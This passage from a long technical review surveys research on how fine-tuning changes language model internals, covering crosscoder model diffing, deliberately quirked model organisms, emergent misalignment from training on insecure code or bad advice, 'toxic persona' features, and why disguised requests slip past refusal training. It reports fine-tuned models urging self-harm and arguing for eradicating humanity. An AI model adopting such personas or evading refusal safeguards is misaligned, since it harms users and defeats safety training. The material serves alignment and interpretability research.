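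If fine-tuning usually wrapped old abilities, we might expect early layers to stay the same and most changes to occur near the output. Activation measurements often show roughly this pattern. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B, each on one task, and compared their activations with the base model's. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, was above 0.96 everywhere. For the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, it was 0.996 in layer 7 and 0.960 in layer 22.

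These high similarities between raw activations are weak evidence that the computation stayed the same. At a similarity of 0.96, a new component at right angles to the old activation can be √(1 − 0.96²) = 28% as long as the whole new activation. At 0.996 the figure is 9%. The study also translated the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, which describes each activation as a combination of a few recurring patterns. The similarity of these features fell steeply as training continued. Part of that drop may come from the autoencoder itself, since an autoencoder built for one model often describes a fine-tuned version poorly.

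Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, examined how fine-tuning changes activations at different layers in 15 models with between 110 million and 6.9 billion weights. In 189 of 190 ordinary training runs, activations changed more in layers closer to the output. The final layer accounted for 98% of the measured change in GPT-2, but only 47% in a small Pythia model.

There is a simple possible explanation, which is that later layers receive larger updates because they are closer to the loss. To test it, Billa rescaled the updates after every training step so that, in each layer,

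‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖ = 0.001

Every layer's weights then changed by the same proportion, in the direction set by training. If unequal step sizes fully explained the tilt towards the output, it should have disappeared.

In some models, layers nearer the output still changed more than earlier ones. This tilt depended partly on how the layers were built. It survived in 10 of 12 cases where the MLP reads the stream after attention has added its output, as in the design described at the start of this reference, but in only 2 of 8 where attention and the MLP read the same stream in parallel. Size also mattered. When trained to predict the next token, a Pythia model with 160 million weights lost the tilt completely, but one with 1.4 billion kept it.

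The concentration of changes near the output is partly a product of unequal step sizes, to a degree that varies between models, but it is still real because developers train with those steps. The experiment undermines the inference that late changes mean fine-tuning has added a wrapper. Even if the concentration remains when steps are equal, it doesn't show that the later layers learned the new behaviour, because their activations also reflect every change made in earlier layers. Billa did not test instruction tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback, so the profile for safety training could differ.

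### What favours each outcome

Fine-tuning is most likely to produce a wrapper when the learning rate is low and an old ability needs only a simple adjustment to give the right answers on the fine-tuning data. That ability may be a shortcut rather than the real skill. If both give the same answers on the data, even a high learning rate may leave the shortcut in place.

Fine-tuning is more likely to amplify an existing mechanism when that mechanism suits the task and already works fairly well, and more likely to rewire the model when it starts out bad at the task and training improves it a lot. Supervised fine-tuning appears to disturb circuits more than reinforcement learning does, at least once performance on the new task is high. Large gradient steps can destroy an old mechanism in almost any of these cases.

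Refusal training could have several of these effects at once. It could amplify an existing signal for harmful intent, and it could also teach the model to rely on alarming words, which often appear in harmful requests and so offer a shortcut like the extra b. Harmless requests that contain the same words would break this pattern, but in the counting experiments such examples helped only when the training steps were large enough. A model could learn to refuse in either way without losing dangerous knowledge, and the models that learned to give wrong counts kept the right ones.

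## What comparing a model before and after fine-tuning reveals

In the experiments on counting letters and tracking objects, researchers knew which ability to look for. Model diffing doesn't require that knowledge, because it compares the internals of two models, usually before and after fine-tuning, to find whatever changed. It could in principle show whether safety training added a few separate mechanisms or altered many old ones. But its main tool, the crosscoder, at first greatly overcounted new features, and even the corrected count doesn't show whether a feature is a new mechanism or an old one used in a new place.

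### How a crosscoder works

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. It extends the sparse autoencoder from one model to two, with a single dictionary of features for both. A feature might be active on French text, for example, or on requests for a summary.

Researchers run the same text through both models and save the activations at one layer, so every token yields a pair, h_base and h_chat. From this pair the crosscoder computes how active each feature j is, a number fⱼ that is zero for nearly all features. It then rebuilds both activations from the same numbers (leaving out constant offsets):

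ĥ_base = Σ fⱼ · bⱼ

ĥ_chat = Σ fⱼ · cⱼ

Here bⱼ is the vector that feature j contributes to the base model, and cⱼ is the one it contributes to the chat model. Training minimises

‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² + λ · Σ fⱼ · (‖bⱼ‖ + ‖cⱼ‖)

The first two terms measure how badly the crosscoder rebuilds the activations. The last is a sparsity penalty, which increases when the crosscoder uses many features or long vectors.

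If a feature matters to only one model, its vector for the other should shrink towards zero. Researchers therefore compare the two lengths:

r = ½ · (1 + (‖c‖ − ‖b‖) / max(‖c‖, ‖b‖))

A feature that is equally strong in both models has r = 0.5, and one that contributes nothing to the base model has r = 1. Researchers commonly call a feature "chat-only" if r is at least 0.9, meaning its base vector is at most a fifth as long as its chat vector.

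Lindsey and colleagues first compared the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with that of its base model. Of a million features, between 4,000 and 5,000 were exclusive to each model. Almost all the shared features pointed the same way in both models, but a few thousand pointed in largely unrelated or even opposite directions. The researchers suspected that in those cases the fine-tuned model used an old concept in a new way. The small share of exclusive features, under 1%, and the stability of most others seem to support the argument that safety fine-tuning is shallow, although most of the exclusive features had no clear meaning, which is a reason to doubt the count.

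### Why most "chat-only" features were not new

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Its crosscoder had 73,728 features, 3,176 of them labelled chat-only. The paper also identified two ways the sparsity penalty could cause a feature to be mislabelled as chat-only.

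One is shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and its feature has activity 1. For a base vector of length w, the base model's part of the loss is (0.3 − w)² + λw, where λw is the penalty on length. This is lowest at w = 0.3 − λ/2. With λ = 0.6, the best length is zero, so the penalty removes the base vector even though the concept is present in the base model.

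The other problem is decoupling. Suppose a concept is equally strong in both models. A shared feature with two vectors of length 1, one for each model, adds 1 + 1 = 2 units of penalty. A base-only feature and a chat-only feature that are always active together also add 2 units and rebuild the activations equally well. Since the loss is the same either way, the crosscoder can learn the separate features, making it look as if fine-tuning removed one concept and added another when both models share the same one.

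To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues found the multiple of each chat-only feature that best fit the base model's activations, did the same for the chat model, and divided the first multiple by the second. A ratio near 0 means the feature is absent from the base model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. By this test, 67% of the 3,176 features were wrongly labeled chat-only.

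They then replaced the penalty with a rule called BatchTopK, which keeps only the most active features across a batch of text, in this case an average of 100 per token. This rule doesn't push useful vectors towards zero. It also discourages splitting a concept into two features, because they would take up two of the limited active places instead of one. The table shows how many features each method assigned to the fine-tuned model alone, with the number that failed the ratio test in brackets.

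| Models compared | Original penalty | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 (2,132 false) | 134 (1 false) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 (1,210 false) | 97 (13 false) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 (1,071 false) | 17 (2 false) |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 (235 false) | 0 |
| A 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 (58 false) | 0 |

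For Gemma, 133 features remained, about 0.2% of the dictionary. That figure depends on the cutoff researchers choose. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK features most specific to the chat model, 301 were less than a fifth as present in the base model as in the chat model, and 979 were less than two fifths as present. Many features seem to be partly new, which is consistent with fine-tuning gradually strengthening old features as well as with it adding new ones.

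Only five features were specific to the base model, so the comparison gives little sign that fine-tuning deleted features. The 134 features specific to the chat model are harder to interpret, because activations were generally larger in that model, which makes every feature look more specific to it. Minder and colleagues interpret the larger activations as amplification of what the two models share.

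### What the surviving features do

The surviving features were much easier to interpret than the false ones. Some were active when the user stated something untrue, asked about the model's own feelings or left out necessary information. Several concerned refusal and were more specific than the single refusal direction that other researchers have studied. One was strongly active on a request for dangerous instructions but not on a remark about disliking a nationality, while another did the reverse.

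These features also influence what the model writes. Minder and colleagues asked the chat model how to make cheese while increasing the activation of one refusal feature at a time. The feature for dangerous instructions made the model decline and mention safety precautions, and the one for stereotypes made it warn against generalising about groups of people. In both cases the model then started talking about cheese, so activating one of these features was not enough to sustain a refusal.

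To measure how much of the chat model's behaviour the features explain, the researchers added them to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They used the KL divergence to measure the gap between the resulting output and the chat model's own. On tokens 2 to 10 of the response, the whole dictionary closed 78% of the gap. The more chat-leaning half of the 3,176 BatchTopK features closed 50%, and the other half closed 6%. Over full responses the dictionary closed 59%, but the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the gap, so a list of new features doesn't include everything that training changed.

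About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Copying the chat model's activations at those markers alone worked about as well as adding the best half of the features. Much of the chat behaviour is therefore concentrated in a few positions. Every chat prompt contains the markers, whatever its topic, so this concentration doesn't limit the behaviour to particular topics, which is the kind of narrowness that matters for safety.

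### Finding changes that ordinary crosscoders miss

The zeros for medical and reasoning training could mean that these models gained no new features, or that the crosscoder missed them. Crosscoders are biased towards shared features even without the faulty penalty. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared feature that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model lowers the total error by 1.2, so training favours it over an exclusive feature that lowers the error in one model by 1.0.

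In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues simulated this competition with artificial data. When the dictionary was too small to hold everything, it included exclusive features only if they were active often, which also made them mix several meanings. In models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones. A dictionary with too little room would leave out a safety mechanism that responds only to one rare kind of request.

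Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) designed *Delta-Crosscoder* for small changes of this kind. It reserves 80% of the dictionary for features that may differ between the models and adds a term to the loss:

‖(h_ft − h_base) − Σ fⱼ · (cⱼ − bⱼ)‖²

where h_ft is the fine-tuned model's activation and the sum covers only the reserved features. These features now have to account for the difference between the models, however little it contributes to the overall error. The training text includes ordinary prompts with replies from each model, so that differences in behaviour show up more often.

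The researchers tried it on ten "model organisms", which are models deliberately fine-tuned to have a known peculiarity. Two Llama models had learned false facts, one about baking cakes and one about a vote on abortion in Kansas. A Gemma model played a game in which it hid the word "gold". A Qwen model had learned a preference for cats from training on number sequences. The other six, all Llama and Qwen models, had learned to give bad medical, financial or sports advice and had become harmful more broadly, an effect that other work links to persona features.

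Delta-Crosscoder found a feature that controlled the peculiarity in all ten fine-tuned models. An earlier design with reserved shared features found one in six models, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders found one in four or five. Controlling the peculiarity usually took only one to three features. As a check, the researchers compared a Llama model with an identical copy of itself. On a scale where 0.5 means equal strength in both models, every reserved feature fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so the added term had not created a false difference.

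The same features also worked in models that never received the special training. The original model correctly said that professional bakers don't recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but it said they do when the researchers added the cake feature's vector to its activations. Adding the bad-advice features produced harmful answers. Kassem and colleagues conclude that the capability for harmful behaviour was already dormant in the original model.

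That conclusion is plausible, but the vector comes from comparing the two models, so it may carry some of what fine-tuning taught. A safer conclusion is that the original model's later layers already respond appropriately to such a signal. If so, fine-tuning needed to produce the signal but not the later layers' response to it. The cat model is an exception. The same intervention made the original model more affectionate towards animals in general, including dogs and elephants, so the specific preference for cats apparently depended on something else that training had changed.

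Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, apply a similar idea to models that are not versions of each other. Their crosscoder divides its dictionary into features for model A, features for model B and shared features, and it fixes the other model's vector at exactly zero for each exclusive feature. They trained it on 100 million matched pairs of activations, half from web text and half from chats, for each of two comparisons:

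- Between Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, they found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama and several for Chinese government narratives in Qwen.
- Between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek version of Qwen3 8B, they found a copyright refusal feature in the OpenAI model and another feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in the DeepSeek one.

Changing the strength of these features changed the answers accordingly, including whether GPT-OSS would reproduce copyrighted text.

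In a simulation with 2,048 invented concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than earlier designs did, but it usually also labelled more shared concepts as exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this worthwhile in a safety audit, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than a false alarm. The extra false alarms make the design poorly suited to estimating how much fine-tuning adds. The researchers also choose the number of exclusive slots in advance, so that number doesn't measure how different two models are.

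### Traces on unrelated text

The peculiarities of narrowly trained models can be visible without a dictionary. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* examined 33 test models of the same four kinds, built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights. The researchers ran 10,000 web texts unrelated to the narrow training through each model as it was before and after that training. They averaged the difference in middle-layer activations across the texts for each of the first five tokens.

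Between 20% and 80% of the 20 tokens that this average favoured most were relevant to the training topic. For the model trained on number sequences, the list included "cat" and "kitty". Adding the difference at greater strength also made models write text resembling their training data. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, one model wrote a heading about a method for baking cakes.

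The researchers then asked an AI agent to work out what each model's training had been about. With these results and five questions to the model, the agent identified the general topic for 91% of the test models. An agent without the results succeeded for only 39%, even with 50 questions. The training had changed activations on nearly any text, but ordinary conversation often revealed little about it.

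These models resemble the earlier hypothetical case where fine-tuning adds the same vector to every activation. The change is small and easy to interpret, but it also appears on inputs that don't resemble the training data. Whether it counts as narrow depends on whether we look at outputs or activations. A mechanism that seems narrow in ordinary use can still be slightly active on every input, and can affect the output when something else pushes the activations in the same direction.

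The likely reason is overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a constant push towards cakes lowers the loss on all of them, and the data contains no other documents on which it would raise the loss. The researchers tested this by restoring the original model's activations along that direction. This worsened predictions of the training documents in all three models, so the push had been useful there. It improved predictions of ordinary web text in two of the models. In the third, a small Gemma model, replacing activations along almost any direction did some damage, so the result was unclear.

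If this explanation is right, mixing in other training data should weaken the push. Adding 4,000 web texts to 40,000 documents about a false fact reduced the traces considerably. With equal amounts of both, the agents' average scores no longer exceeded the level for recognising the general topic. But the models also learned the false facts less well, especially a small Llama model, whose traces had almost vanished with the first 4,000 texts. This resembles the linear example in which harmless requests kept the effect of refusal training from spreading. Unrelated data narrows a change because side effects on that data raise the training loss.

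This also raises doubts about whether test models are good stand-ins for real ones. Ordinary chat training covers many topics, and the same method found little or no trace of it. Training on a more realistic specialised domain left traces of intermediate strength. The researchers also compared a narrowly trained chat model with its base model, so the difference included all the chat training. The narrow training still dominated, and the agents identified its topic about as well as before. Delta-Crosscoder's ten successes come from the same kinds of test model, so its success rate on commercial safety training could be much lower.

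Chat training may have changed the model substantially even though these traces are missing. Averaging over thousands of texts mostly cancels out changes that depend on the prompt, leaving only what the texts have in common. Many of Gemma's new features were also active on template tokens, which plain web text lacks. Safety training could therefore change how a model processes every chat without leaving a constant trace.

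### New features are not proof of new circuits

A feature can count as chat-only even if the base model already had the concept and fine-tuning changed only what triggers it. Suppose the base model has a feature for an assistant declining a request, which is active only once the refusal has begun. After fine-tuning, the same pattern also appears earlier, at the end of the user's harmful question. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggest that something like this happens. A crosscoder computes one activation per feature and uses it for both models, so to represent the pattern where it is active only in the chat model, the crosscoder needs a feature whose base vector is zero, and such a feature is classed as chat-only.

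Even with a better sparsity rule, a feature that looks new may be a revision of an old one. In a worked example by Minder and colleagues, even the ideal dictionary contains a chat-only feature for an old concept that the chat model uses in new contexts. Their original crosscoder also contained 109 pairs of features, one chat-only and one base-only, that pointed in nearly the same direction. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features were active mostly in different contexts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which every feature existed in both models. Their crosscoder represented features that were rarely active in both models at once as exclusive to one model. Some of Gemma's 133 surviving features may therefore be revisions, and Minder and colleagues say that their method can't identify which ones.

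A crosscoder can also miss a new pathway, because it describes activity at one layer, not the connections that produce it. For example, training might connect an existing harm signal to existing words of apology without creating a new feature. Shared features also don't prove that the old computation survived, since networks with different weights can have matching features. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction for sycophancy from Llama, translated it through the shared features and used it to make Qwen sycophantic, even though the two models were trained separately.

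Diffing can still give evidence about whether added mechanisms are narrow and loosely coupled. The contexts in which a feature is active show how narrow it is, and several refusal features in Gemma respond to specific kinds of request. There is less evidence about coupling, and the closest test, which restored a single direction, concerned false facts in small models. For refusal, researchers would also need to trace which components produce a new feature and check whether those components already did a similar job in the base model.

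## When training on a narrow task changes behaviour broadly

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow task can make it harmful or hostile on unrelated topics, which researchers call emergent misalignment. This is the strongest counterexample to the premise that what training adds is narrow, although Gemma's specialised refusal features fit that premise.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code containing a security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, but its answers to other questions changed too. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity.

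The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight questions they had selected, and in 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Another language model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so that gibberish did not count.

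Two controls help narrow down the cause. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes in its summary of the experiment that training on secure code did not have this effect. Training on the same insecure code also mostly failed to produce it when the user asked for the code as teaching material for a security course. The flawed code was therefore not enough by itself, and the effect seems to have depended on what the code implied about whoever was supplying it.

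### Turning up a persona feature

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a mechanism. They began by showing that training GPT-4o on bad advice in any of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, made it broadly misaligned, as insecure code had, while good advice in the same areas did not. Reinforcement learning had the same effect on a reasoning model when the grader rewarded bad advice, even though a reward is a single number that carries far less information than a written example.

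"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o after harmful fine-tuning. The autoencoder had 2.1 million features and was trained on text from the model's pretraining data. The paper picked the 1,000 features whose activity on 44 test prompts had risen most after the fine-tuning, then added each feature's direction to the original GPT-4o's activations to see which ones made the model misaligned.

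The most powerful feature was one they call the toxic persona. In pretraining text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the original model misaligned, and turning it down suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The rise in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. Several other influential features concerned sarcasm, including one for sarcastic bad advice.

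Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, some of them malicious. Fine-tuning on bad advice would then strengthen an existing malicious character rather than add a new one, because this makes the bad advice more probable and so lowers the loss. The character also does other bad things, so the model's behaviour changes broadly.

The method is somewhat biased towards this conclusion, because an autoencoder trained on pretraining text describes activations in terms of features found in that text and would easily miss a feature that fine-tuning had built from scratch. The steering results are stronger evidence, since the original model already gives harmful answers when steered along the toxic persona direction.

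The effect was also easy to reverse. The researchers fine-tuned the model trained on insecure code on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, after which 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. The same amount of training on correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%, although that model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. A change can therefore affect behaviour broadly and still be shallow, in the sense that a few training steps undo it.

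### Forcing the model to learn only the narrow task

The persona account explains how narrow training could have a broad effect, but a model could instead learn to give bad medical advice and otherwise behave normally. Turner and Soligo (2025) tried to train such a model in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* and found it difficult. Mixing in good advice on other topics did not work. The model still became broadly misaligned when a sixth of the data was bad medical advice, and when they diluted the bad advice enough to prevent that, the model hardly learned to give it.

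They succeeded by adding a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on other topics:

loss = −log p(bad medical answer) + λ · KL(original model, trained model)

They computed the second term only on non-medical questions. With λ large enough, the model learned the narrow task alone.

| Training | Bad answers to medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | about 60% | about 40% |
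| Bad medical advice diluted 1:12 with good advice on other topics | under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice with the penalty | up to 65% | 0% |

With a weaker penalty, some models gave no misaligned answers to general questions until the researchers scaled up the weight update. Those models had learned the broad change, but too weakly for it to show in their answers. Narrow fine-tuning leaves similar traces on unrelated text.

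Turner and Soligo then compared the narrow and general solutions in three forms: a single vector added to the activations, a rank-1 LoRA update and a rank-32 LoRA update. They measured efficiency by scaling each solution to different sizes and recording its loss on the medical training data. The general solution reached a lower loss than the narrow one, usually at a smaller size.

To measure stability, they replaced each solution x with

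x′ = √(1 − ε²) · x + ε · y

where y is random noise at right angles to x, and ε sets how much of it to mix in. The loss of the narrow solution rose faster as ε increased. Finally, they removed the penalty from models that had already learned the narrow solution and continued training. The models drifted back to the general one.

It is odd that a general model, which gives bad answers on every topic, fits bad medical advice better than a narrow model, which gives them only on medical questions. In the discussion below the post, the research team suggested that the narrow model has to distinguish medical questions from others, and that rare mistakes raise the loss sharply. Suppose the general model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.8, so its average loss is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. Suppose the narrow model gives it 0.9 on 95% of questions, but only 0.01 on the 5% it fails to recognize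 as medical. The narrow model's average probability is higher, at about 0.86, but its average loss is also higher, at about 0.33.

Another commenter objected that language models recognize medical questions very well and could treat doubtful cases as medical, which would be unlikely to make them praise dictators. Nobody in the discussion had tested the explanation directly.

Later work supports the main finding. Soligo, Turner and colleagues published a conference paper with nearly the same title in 2026. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that this paper again found the general solution much easier to reach. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules, looking for a better-behaved solution. No schedule produced a clearly better-aligned model at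 a similar or lower training loss. However, all these runs used the same data, and a schedule only changes the size of the training steps.

### Replications and where the effect is weak

Persona features also appear in models other than GPT-4o. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, compared four open-weight models before and after harmful fine-tuning. Features for deception, sarcasm and jailbreak personas became more active, while features for safety and the assistant's identity became less active. Steering a single feature in an aligned model caused up to 62% of its answers to be misaligned. The researchers searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

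Nadaf looked for a persona structure in a 14-billion-parameter chat model before any harmful training. Nadaf gave the model the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. The difference in activations gave a few directions, which were largely the same across four unrelated topics. Nadaf then removed or added these directions.

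| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Harmful fine-tuning alone | 27.7% |
| Removing the persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Removing random directions instead | 27.5% |
| Adding the persona directions to the original model, at the highest usable strength | 45.4% |

This is good evidence that harmful fine-tuning used something already in the model. But removing the directions after fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misalignment, so either the model had other ways of expressing it or the later intervention was weaker. Nadaf also took the directions from a model that had already been chat-trained, so it is unclear whether they came from pretraining.

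The same study did not reproduce the original control result. Models fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5–8.0% for models fine-tuned on the version framed as teaching material. These rates are low and the model is smaller than GPT-4o, but the result weakens the claim that implied intent is what matters.

Domingues and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with eight open-weight models and 13 harmful datasets. They tested eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, and left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, they calculated

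Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

so 0 means no change and 1 means the model always misbehaves. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B down to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Part of the highest score may reflect lost ability, since that model also did worse on ordinary benchmarks. The lowest may have a technical cause, because the LoRA updates left much of that model's unusual architecture untouched.

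Training on insecure code, the dataset that started this research, produced no misaligned answers to the original eight questions in this comparison, but it increased discrimination by 0.18. Emergent misalignment is repeatable, but narrow harmful training does not always produce it, and a short list of questions can miss it.

### Rival explanations

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the persona account exaggerates how general the effect is. They measured how far each of 822 prompts from real conversations was from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 model-dataset combinations. They averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time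 and reported the result from the best layer, so the relationship for individual prompts is probably weaker.

This pattern resembles the rule for a single linear layer, where training on one input changes the output on another in proportion to how much the two inputs overlap. By contrast, when a prompt told models to play an evil character, distance from the training data did not consistently predict which of their answers were harmful.

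Li and colleagues also found that the internal change varied with the data. In one model, the directions for misalignment from medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine of 0.77, but the medical and insecure-code directions were unrelated, with a cosine of −0.04. When they removed the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice, misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. An earlier experiment, described in the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), had suggested a common direction, because removing a single direction removed the misalignment.

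These results are evidence against the idea that fine-tuning switches on a single evil persona everywhere. They are compatible with a weaker account, in which different data strengthen different mixtures of existing features and the effect is strongest on prompts that resemble the training data. Wang and colleagues had already found that different datasets activated different sets of persona features and led to different kinds of misbehaviour.

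A second rival explanation is forgetting. Harmful fine-tuning might wear away earlier safety training, returning the model to habits from pretraining. In support of this, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found some evidence that training on the most upvoted human answers to chemistry questions also caused broad misalignment, though less than training on the most downvoted ones. But forgetting cannot be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on bad advice made a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

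### The cheapest change can be broad

Emergent misalignment fits the idea that gradient descent lowers the loss with the smallest change to the weights, but it shows that the smallest change can still affect behaviour broadly. For a single linear layer, gradient descent ends at the solution closest to the original weights. In Turner and Soligo's experiments, the general solution usually changed the weights less than the narrow one. If pretraining has already built a feature for a malicious character, strengthening that feature takes a smaller change than building a rule that applies only to medicine.

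The third premise of the shallow-safety argument therefore does not always hold. How narrow a change is depends on which features the model already has and how well they fit the training data. Training can favour broad features even when the data include examples that should count against them, as it did when five sixths of the data was good advice.

Another part of the premise is that an added mechanism is loosely coupled to the rest of the network, and Nadaf's results cast doubt on this too. Removing the persona directions during fine-tuning stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself. In a separate experiment, Nadaf prevented fine-tuning from changing the weights along directions that earlier harmful updates had shared. This slightly reduced the broad misalignment, but it also made the model much worse at writing as a capable wrongdoer when asked to, which suggests that the misalignment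 depends partly on features the model also uses to portray villains in fiction.

These findings show that refusal training could have broad effects if a model learns to refuse by strengthening a general disposition to avoid harm, but they don't show that it does.

### Whether safety training can use the same shortcut

Training on a little good behaviour might strengthen a helpful persona, if a little bad advice can strengthen a harmful one. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, using a 7-billion-parameter model that had no safety training and gave unsafe answers to over 90% of harmful requests. They fine-tuned it on 500 ordinary examples and 500 safe responses to only one kind of harmful request, either harassment or illegal acts. Even the least successful of these models gave harmful answers about 56 percentage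 points less often across a wide range of categories. Models trained on all the categories were safer still.

A general habit of refusing could produce the same result without any change of persona. To check for this, the researchers based the safe responses on different ethical theories. Models trained on responses that weighed consequences later agreed more with utilitarian statements, and models trained on responses based on duties agreed more with statements about duty. The models had evidently learned something more specific than refusal that carried over beyond the training task, at least in their answers about ethics.

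OpenAI tested the idea on a larger scale in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026). Researchers replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with health conversations, in which they rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. The resulting model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 17 of 19 tests outside health, and scored an average of 11.3 percentage points higher across all 19. The tests included deception and cheating on programming tasks.

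In a related run with conversations on many topics, the improvement depended on rewarding good traits. The researchers found no significant improvement when they rewarded general helpfulness on the same conversations. The model trained for good traits also refused more often, but it still did better on most tests when the researchers counted only the questions that both models answered.

Broad effects alone would not make such training durable. In GPT-4o, about 140 good examples were enough to suppress a harmful persona, and harmful examples might suppress a helpful one just as easily. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models to give bad medical advice. On three broader alignment tests, scored from 0 to 1, scores fell by 0.27 to 0.46 for a model without the reinforcement learning, but by only 0.07 to 0.16 for the model trained for good traits.

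This difference is encouraging, but the comparison model did not go through this stage of reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have made it just as resistant. If personas come from pretraining text, developers could also try to strengthen the helpful ones during pretraining, for instance by adding examples of well-behaved AI.

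## How refusal training works inside the network and why jailbreaks pass it

A model could learn to refuse by strengthening a general disposition to avoid harm, as the persona experiments suggest, or by learning a response to requests like those in its safety data. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* examined this in a small transformer trained on artificial data. Its results favour the second possibility and suggest why jailbreaks work. Studies of full-sized chat models support part of this account but also show that some jailbreaks work differently.

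### Refusal training in a small model

The study divides a request into an operator (the task) and an operand (what the task applies to). Neither is harmful by itself, so a model has to consider the two together. "Design a bomb" is unsafe, but "design a cycle" and "provide the history of bombs" are not.

In the artificial version, the operand is a string of 15 to 25 symbols from a formal grammar, and an operator replaces each symbol with another according to a fixed rule. Every request contains two operators, which the model applies in turn. For some strings, eight of the ten operators in the safety data were safe and two were unsafe, and for the other strings these numbers were reversed.

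The researchers first trained a transformer with about 3 million weights to carry out every kind of request. They then trained it to carry out only the safe ones and answer the rest with a row of identical "null" symbols, which stand in for stock refusals such as "I can't assist". They compared supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and a form of unlearning that minimises loss(right output) − γ · loss(wrong output), which also lowers the wrong output's probability.

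All three methods seemed to work almost perfectly. Accuracy was at least 99.6% on unsafe requests and 98.6% on safe ones.

### What the weight update does

The researchers then looked at which directions the weight update ΔW writes to in the MLP layers of the last two blocks. Most weight matrices can't produce every possible output. For example, a matrix that turns (a, b) into (a, 0) never writes along the second direction. A matrix's null space is the set of inputs it turns into zero, which in this example are those of the form (0, b). Its left null space is the set of output directions it never writes to, which is the null space of the matrix with its rows and columns swapped.

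Suppose a stands for a request's topic and b for how harmful the request appears. The old matrix W outputs (a, 0), and safety training adds an update ΔW that outputs (0, b).

| Request | Input | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Harmful | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Harmful but disguised | (1, 0.1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0.1) |

Later layers can produce a refusal when the second number is large. The first number is the same as before, so the network still does the old computation.

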